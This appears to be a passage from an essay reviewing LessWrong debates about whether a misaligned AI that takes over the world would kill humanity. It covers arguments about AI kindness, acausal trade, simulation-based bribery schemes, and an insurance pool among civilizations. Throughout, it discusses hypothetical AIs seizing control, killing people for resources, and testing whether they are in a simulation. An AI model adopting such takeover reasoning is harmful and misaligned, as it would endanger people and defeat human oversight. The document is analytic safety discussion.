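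Yudkowsky replied that by "dumb" players he had meant players that could still simulate the others faithfully, and that he hadn't realized the discussion was about humans. He apologized for the misunderstanding. Dai found another comment from the same thread in which Yudkowsky plainly described a game between Dai and a smart player.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the conclusion would follow only if people could make their decision to build an AI depend on whether it would cooperate. He said they can't do this at present, so an AI has no reason to cooperate with them. He also claimed that this made the situation unlike a prisoner's dilemma. Dai objected that the original game doesn't require players to be able to make their choices depend on each other's. Yudkowsky had suggested that players could do this by simulating or reasoning about one another, but Dai thought he had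 been too optimistic about humans' ability to do so.

Dai seems right that Yudkowsky once applied the theory to humans. But the second comment Dai found already contained the exception Soares relies on. In it, Yudkowsky warned that a person who reasons wrongly about such an agent will lose out, because their action does not depend on what the agent actually does.

### Christiano's case for slight concern

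Some people who accepted Soares's argument about decision theory told him that an AI might still learn to be kind during training. He responded in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He argued that kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but that a reputation for honesty or an easily readable mind could serve the same purpose. He added that human empathy may depend on people using the same mental processes to model others as to model themselves, which an AI need not do. He also argued that an AI that began with something like kindness might discard it when resolving conflicts among its goals. A commenter who had reviewed much of the opposing work replied that an agent that already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would try to avoid changes that removed that value.

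In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged Soares on the narrower question of why an indifferent AI would kill people. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argued that it would do so for resources and to stop them from building a rival. Christiano asked for numbers, and guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought most of this gain would come from expanding faster, because keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI by about a month.

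Christiano argued that with so little at stake, even very weak reasons to spare people could decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that to protect the environment or respect gods they don't believe in. An AI might have an equally slight concern for the civilization that made it.

His other reason was trade, since humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. They could, for example, simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and offer those AIs resources for behaving kindly. He also thought that cooperation through correlated choices, of the kind Oesterheld describes, was enough to make an AI care a tiny bit.

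Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50 percent. He thought that AIs fighting one another might need to expand as fast as possible, that a weak AI might have to kill many people to win, and that an AI might have its own plans for the Earth. He considered each of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

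In reply, Soares admitted that he hadn't thought much about the question and was not arguing with high confidence that humanity would not get even a small future, perhaps on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing people. Cooperation through correlated choices still seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him. His main concern was losing the rest of the universe.

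Carl Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that it would be deceptive to say near-certain death was the likely outcome if it was not. Soares answered that his post was about AIs that are indifferent to humans, and that whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate question. Shulman replied that even an indifferent AI could have practical reasons to spare people, such as trade or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react. He added that the AI would not need to kill anyone to prevent the danger of a rival AI, since assigning several superintelligent guards to each human would take very little of its resources. Soares did not return to the point about trade in that exchange, though another participant referred Shulman back to Soares's 2022 arguments.

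### Whether a little kindness would be enough

In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano set trade aside and argued only about kindness, by which he meant caring about what existing weak creatures want. He estimated that humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to such kindness. He therefore found it strange to be about 90 percent sure that AIs would devote less than a trillionth.

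Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain human kindness. Christiano replied that if so many separate factors contribute to kindness, other minds will probably have some of them too. He thought a stronger opposing argument was that training might remove any kindness from AIs, because developers keep training them as they become smarter, whereas evolution shaped humans while they were not very intelligent. But he thought this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

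Soares acknowledged that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in exactly the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that the AI would do it in the right way. It might grant every wish, in which case only the people most careful about what they asked for would survive. It is also unclear whether satisfying a baby's preferences would mean letting the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans have the kind of concern Christiano described, because people who helped fish or aliens would be tempted to reshape them according to human values.

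Christiano answered that people whose help is unwelcome usually try something else, and that an AI unsure how to help could leave humans alone. The exchange moved Soares somewhat toward thinking that a random unfriendly AI would keep people around and "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them. Dai suggested that an AI that had picked up a trace of human kindness might also have picked up a trace of human cruelty, and he thought he might prefer a quick death to whatever such an AI did with people. Christiano agreed that an AI might have harmful preferences about humans. He claimed only that complete indifference was not a good reason to expect extinction, and he thought a 50 percent chance of extinction was practically as alarming as a 95 percent chance.

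### Large shares and tiny ones

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism of the 2022 post. He agreed that decision theory would not make an AI hand over a large part of the universe. But he thought Soares had not refuted the claim that it would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on existing people. Greenblatt complained that Soares had devoted much of the post to whether an AI would give up half the universe, and had almost conceded the smaller amount when he returned to it at the end.

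The criticism is mostly fair. Soares did argue about a single star system, but the 10⁻²⁴ calculation is about whether the AI was released because of a promise. It doesn't apply to a distant AI that offers its own resources in trade. Against such a trade, Soares argues only that the distant AI's resources would go further elsewhere and that other causes would compete for them. Neither argument shows that saving a planet would take too many resources.

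In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 70 percent likely that this motive will exist and be strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing them. People could still die in the takeover itself or because an AI wanted them dead.

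The 85 percent covers kindness, acausal trade and sales to aliens together, so it doesn't show how much Greenblatt expects from trade alone. A reader who accepted his reasoning gave much lower figures, with about 1 percent each for kindness and for trade with quantum branches where humans had built a friendly AI, and 5 to 10 percent for all dealings with aliens.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Their best guess is that the hope for such an outcome is an illusion, because the AI's other preferences would distort this small preference. The AI might edit people to suit itself, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. It might also count all animals as people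 and build a paradise for nematodes.

These are objections to relying on an AI's kindness, and they apply less directly to trade. A friendly AI trading for human survival could set the terms and refuse to trade for edited humans or nematodes.

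## Whether surviving civilizations could pay the right AI enough

A reader commenting on Soares's 2022 post suggested that humans in other quantum branches could trade for our survival, a possibility Soares had mostly left out. The reader argued that if alignment (getting an AI to act on human values) is not completely impossible, people in some neighboring branches have achieved it. Those branches might have roughly as much weight as the ones where people fail. Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer, would know which AI to trade with, or would want to trade. In 2024 David Matolcsi set out a similar plan in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He had found the reader's comment only shortly before publishing. He, Soares and Greenblatt argued about the plan at length in the comments.

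### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi proposes that if people build a friendly AI and control a large part of the universe, they should use a little of it to simulate civilizations that are about to build a superintelligence. An unfriendly AI that takes over one of these simulated worlds passes the test if it prevents rival AIs, leaves people otherwise unharmed, and then rewrites itself so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on. Nelson had proposed threatening a destructive copy with shutdown, but Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be glad to exist, partly so that the offer doesn't count as a threat.

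A real unfriendly AI would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if not, so it should spare them if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. It can still take the rest of the universe.

In his post, Matolcsi says he would give the ten planets to an AI that left people alone, with deductions in proportion to the number it killed during the takeover. He would give two if the AI left only some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran uploads of them that had real experiences. Improvements to the Earth could earn the AI another ten. He thinks an AI could predict such preferences much as it learned to predict what its trainers would reward, so nobody has to define human values precisely.

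Soares repeated his 2022 objection that running more copies does nothing to sway a paperclip maximizer. For such an AI, the condition above is the earlier inequality about branch weights in another form. If each friendly world runs *n* simulations, the AI should accept when

10*n* × weight of friendly worlds > weight of unfriendly worlds

and 10*n* is just the number of planets that each friendly world pays. A million simulations at ten planets each are worth the same as one at ten million. Matolcsi agreed, but he would still run many of them, because the first AI to take over might reason causally and care mostly about where it is itself.

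One planet may be too little to offer, since keeping the Earth habitable could slow the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, which Matolcsi gives as one part in five billion of the reachable universe. The AI could lose more than that to expanding aliens. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones must be at least 100 million light-years away, or they would already be here, and concludes that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of its resources by waiting a year. He thinks people would readily give up a ten-millionth, which is again ten times what the AI would lose.

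His upper limit is a little too low. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so if both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light and the aliens were that close, a year's delay would lose the AI about three parts in 100 million. An offer of one part in 10 million would then be only 3.3 times the loss, and the AI would need to assign at least a 23 percent chance to being in a simulation. Survivors could offer more.

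A larger reward might not protect people during the takeover itself. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing people at that stage, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant partners. Oliver Habryka added that delay gives someone time to build a rival AI. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction, and that the prospect of losing a few planets from its reward wouldn't stop it.

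### Telling a simulation from reality

Matolcsi agrees with Soares's 2022 argument that people with present-day technology could not fool a superintelligence with a simulation. But the simulators he imagines have galaxies of resources and a friendly AI to help them, and they only need to fool an AI that is just smart enough to take over the world. If computers can't run a convincing simulation, they could let life evolve on a real planet under a fake sky. They could also interfere with the AI's sensors, or even its thinking, though he is not sure that would be ethical.

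The plan also requires the AI to bind itself before it becomes much smarter, colonizes space on a large scale or runs experiments to find out whether its world is real. An AI in the real world will grow more confident that its world is real as it expands, but by then it will have bound itself. Binding itself reliably might take the AI a long time, since it must solve the alignment problem for itself. Matolcsi thinks it would want to solve that problem anyway before building smarter successors.

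One commenter objected that an unfriendly AI could use the same strategy. After winning, it could simulate its younger self and reward the copies that ignored humans, and if it won in most branches, it could run far more simulations than people could. Matolcsi replied that the rewards take most of the resources. Some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, whereas an AI with linear goals has no reason to give up more than one planet to gain one. This reply seems to answer the objection for a paperclip maximizer.

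Offering payment doesn't help with an AI that ignores arguments for acausal trade altogether. Yair Halberstadt suggested that an AI might see the case for sparing people and still not act on it. Matolcsi was sympathetic, observing that some people who are shrewd in politics would never give up anything real because of a simulation argument.

### How much weight the survivors have

Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success may simply be unsure whether the problem is within this civilization's abilities. Whichever answer is right, nearly all the branches that start from today may end the same way, rather than 20 percent of them ending in success. Soares suspects that nearly all do end the same way. In his example, humanity fails, and would have succeeded only if 75 quantum events with even odds had all gone differently. The survivors' branches would then have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the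 weight, or 2.6 × 10⁻²³. By his rough estimate, even if the survivors spent everything they had, they would struggle to buy a single star for the branches where humanity failed.

The figure 2⁻⁷⁵ is a ratio of branch weights, while the 10⁻²⁴ in Soares's argument about a star system is the chance that people's decision to release an AI depended on its later choice. The numbers are close because Soares compared both with one star's share of the reachable universe. He explained in 2024 that 75 marked roughly the point where surviving civilizations could no longer offer enough for a star, and was not his estimate of how bad humanity's position is.

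The trade could become impossible much sooner. If keeping people alive takes a hundred-millionth of the AI's resources, survivors more than 26 such events away can't compensate it. Matolcsi and Greenblatt both acknowledged that trade gets difficult if only one branch in a billion or ten billion survives.

Matolcsi's main answer is that the comparison should start much earlier, perhaps 200 years ago. The other civilization only has to be similar enough that his proposing the trade here is evidence that someone there would carry out something like it. Over decades, quantum events affect which people are born, and Soares agreed that 75 such events, starting 50 years ago, would very likely be enough. But he objected that hardly anyone survives in the branches that split off late, where survivors would recognize the people they were rescuing. Survivors are more common in branches that split off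 early, but they have many more lost populations to care about. Matolcsi replied that there are also more survivors to contribute resources, so only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters.

He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares could not consistently believe both that the survivors' weight was so small and that his work on AI safety was worthwhile. Quantum events determined whether Soares was born. If those events change the odds of success by less than 2⁻⁷⁵, then his whole career does too, and he would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Greenblatt supposed instead that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher without Soares. In that case, a single quantum event 35 years ago could have changed the risk by that amount, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

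Soares answered that his choices matter in worlds where the outcome is sensitive to them, and that he doesn't know whether this is such a world. His reply seems sound. Greenblatt's figure averages over all the ways the world might be, including ones where success is within easy reach, so it can be far higher than the survivors' weight in a world where people fail badly. Greenblatt noted that his argument blurred this distinction. Soares's best guess was still that saving a doomed Earth from 2024 onward would take more than 75 events, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

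### Finding the right AI

The survivors also need to know which AI to trade with. Unfriendly AIs will have different goals, and Soares thought that survivors would struggle to work out what killed people in other branches. A commenter argued that if it takes 100 bits to specify one possible AI, people would need 2¹⁰⁰ simulations, about 10³⁰, to cover them all. As with Nelson's scheme, the simulations don't need to cover every AI, because a goal that is rare among real AIs can be equally rare among simulated ones. Matolcsi suggested that the survivors in each branch choose an AI by a quantum lottery. An AI that arises in one branch out of 2¹⁰⁰ then gets an offer from one friendly branch out of 2¹⁰⁰, so the deal is as good as before.

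The lottery works only if survivors can draw from the AIs that physics really produces, and Soares doubted that they could. He compared their task to guessing the positions of the particles in a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Hardly any plausible guess would return to the corner if time ran backward. In the same way, he expected survivors to simulate plausible civilizations that almost never occur. If their guesses contain *N* bits of error, the AI's chance of being in a simulation falls in proportion to 2⁻ᴺ. Twenty bits would reduce it by a factor of about a million, and he thought that even a mature superintelligence could easily be off by 1,000 bits.

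Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same trouble telling which worlds are likely to be real. Suppose that evolved life builds a friendly AI in half of all branches, and in each of those branches simulates two worlds where an unfriendly AI takes over. There are then two simulated unfriendly AIs for every real one, so a young AI that knew only this should think it 2/3 likely that it is in a simulation. Now it learns that its planet's gravity is 9.8 m/s², that the local species has two eyes and that its creator is called Sam Altman. Each fact is surprising, but the AI can't tell whether it is more common in real worlds or simulated ones, so its estimate should stay at 2/3.

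Another commenter, dxu, asked what an ideal reasoner would conclude if it preferred the shortest description of everything it had seen. dxu argued that a simulation takes longer to describe, because the description must cover the physical universe and also say where in it the simulation is. Matolcsi thought the two descriptions were equally long, since describing an AI on Earth also means saying where the Earth is. Soares endorsed dxu's argument and added that simulators have 2ᴺ possible worlds to choose from, so specifying the right one takes another *N* bits.

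By then neither expected to persuade the other, and Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges. Soares accepted, but he changed his mind while they were settling the terms in private, so the bet never took place. He conceded that his argument about targeting was wrong, because simulators could wait until real aliens nearby were about to release an unfriendly AI and use that world as their sample. Even a poor sample would do, as long as the AIs couldn't tell which group they were in and the two groups' values didn't differ in a way they could predict. Unfriendly AIs as a whole would then control more by accepting such deals than by refusing them.

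The concession leaves the trade dependent on the AI being unable to detect a simulation. Soares still thought fooling a superintelligence would be hard unless real aliens were involved, and in that case he saw no reason for the simulators to hide, since they could buy the aliens from the AI, much like the sale of stored minds he had described in 2022. He accepted that buyers acting on an agreement rather than a whim were more common than he had implied. Matolcsi also wanted some simulations without real aliens, so that an AI with no friendly neighbors would still have to wonder whether it was in a simulation.

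### Whether survivors would want to pay

In 2022 Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because two people can have more fun together than in separate rooms. If so, survivors who give up part of their universe lose more than the rescued world gains. A commenter replied that company adds very little beyond the 150 or so people anyone can know well, so two rooms of a trillion people are practically as good as one room of two trillion. Another objected that the first commenter was confusing how much someone would enjoy other people's company with how good it is that those people exist.

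Matolcsi concedes that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, because it gives up ten planets to save one. He favors it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. That goal has steeply diminishing returns, since it is mostly achieved once those people are safe. Dai's 2010 point that value adds up across possible worlds then supports the trade. If the first planet in each world matters most, there is a gain in giving up a few planets in a world that has billions to save the only one in another.

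Not everyone would have to agree to the trade. Matolcsi calculates that if everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own a hundred-millionth of it, which is how much he estimates a year's delay would lose. Offering ten times that would take the shares of 800 people.

Habryka wasn't sure he would spend his share this way. He thought it would be much easier to recreate the Earth in a universe people already controlled than to pay an AI to preserve it in another. A commenter similarly argued that survivors could ask for a painless death for everyone and then simulate the same people at home. Matolcsi admitted that his view was probably incoherent, but said he would still pay. The trade therefore needs survivors who want people to go on living where they are, not just survivors who want people like them to exist somewhere.

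Survivors may also stop wanting to honor the deal. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he feared that after a million years of safety, he would no longer think trading ten planets for one was a good deal. Wei Dai replied that people can't bind their later selves this way, just as a child can't bind their adult self to spend all their money on comic books. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well honor a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money that way. Dai answered that people today value each extra dollar less as they get richer, but future utilitarians won't, so they would find giving up even that fraction a real sacrifice.

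Another commenter pointed out that the AI doesn't need to be certain that survivors will keep their word. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance they will, a promise of ten planets is worth five to it, and it should still spare people if the chance that it is in a simulation is above 1/6. Matolcsi ended with a weaker promise than he had intended. If he lives to see humanity succeed, he will argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it, unless someone finds a serious new objection.

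### An insurance pool among civilizations

If too few human branches survive, other species might provide the resources instead. Greenblatt imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50 percent risk of AI takeover. If each species promises a thousandth of its future resources to rescue the others, a species dies only if AIs take over all three planets, so its risk falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. All three would want this agreement before learning which of them were competent. Greenblatt argued that an agent following updateless decision theory would keep to it afterwards, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging.

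Soares put the idea into numbers, and Greenblatt accepted his summary. Each member pays a millionth of its resources if it survives, one member in a thousand survives, and the AI accepts a thousandfold loss to cover distance, fees and a margin over other offers. The share of its universe that the AI spends on people is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

Greenblatt estimates that a trillionth might be enough to keep people as uploads. That is too little to compensate for a year's delay, which would take a hundred-millionth by Matolcsi's estimate. To offer that much, each member would have to promise about 1 percent of everything it had.

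Soares doubted that competent civilizations would join the agreement. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumor who wants to join a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at age ten. But the agreement works only if members decide without considering how competent they are, and Soares thought this made it like a contract that is void if anyone reads the fine print. A civilization should accept such a condition only if the deal is worth more to it than the knowledge it must ignore. Civilizations able to see this would also see better uses for their resources. They could pay the AI that a few rogues at home had nearly released, since they would know its goals, or they could simulate the dead civilizations themselves instead of paying AIs.

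A later commenter answered part of this by arguing that the party to the agreement would be the friendly AI that humanity might have built. That AI could set aside how competent its makers were without impairing its own reasoning. Partners could then value its promise by the probability, judged in advance, that people would build it, rather than by how much weight its branches turned out to have.

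Soares also worried that the failures were correlated. If alignment is too hard for any civilization like this one, a pool of a thousand such civilizations may have no survivors. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of the cases where AI takes over here, more than 0.1 percent of similar civilizations would keep control, and that this would be enough to rescue the rest. A May 2025 LessWrong post discussed whether civilizations should randomize their choices if one survivor can rescue others. That would make their failures less correlated, unless alignment were too hard for all of them.

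Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 35 percent and took Soares's figure to be about 85 percent. At the end of their exchange, he guessed that insurance was 35 percent likely to matter on his own view of the risk and 20 percent likely on Soares's, provided that kindness had not already saved people. The later commenter gave a 30 percent chance that people would substantially survive through some insurance trade if nothing requiring fewer resources had saved them. Matolcsi gave no figure for the trade itself, but thought it was a strong argument against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80 percent. When asked what people should expect after an intelligence explosion, Soares first suggested "oblivion". He expected other influences, such as sales to nearby aliens, to far outweigh any insurance trades.
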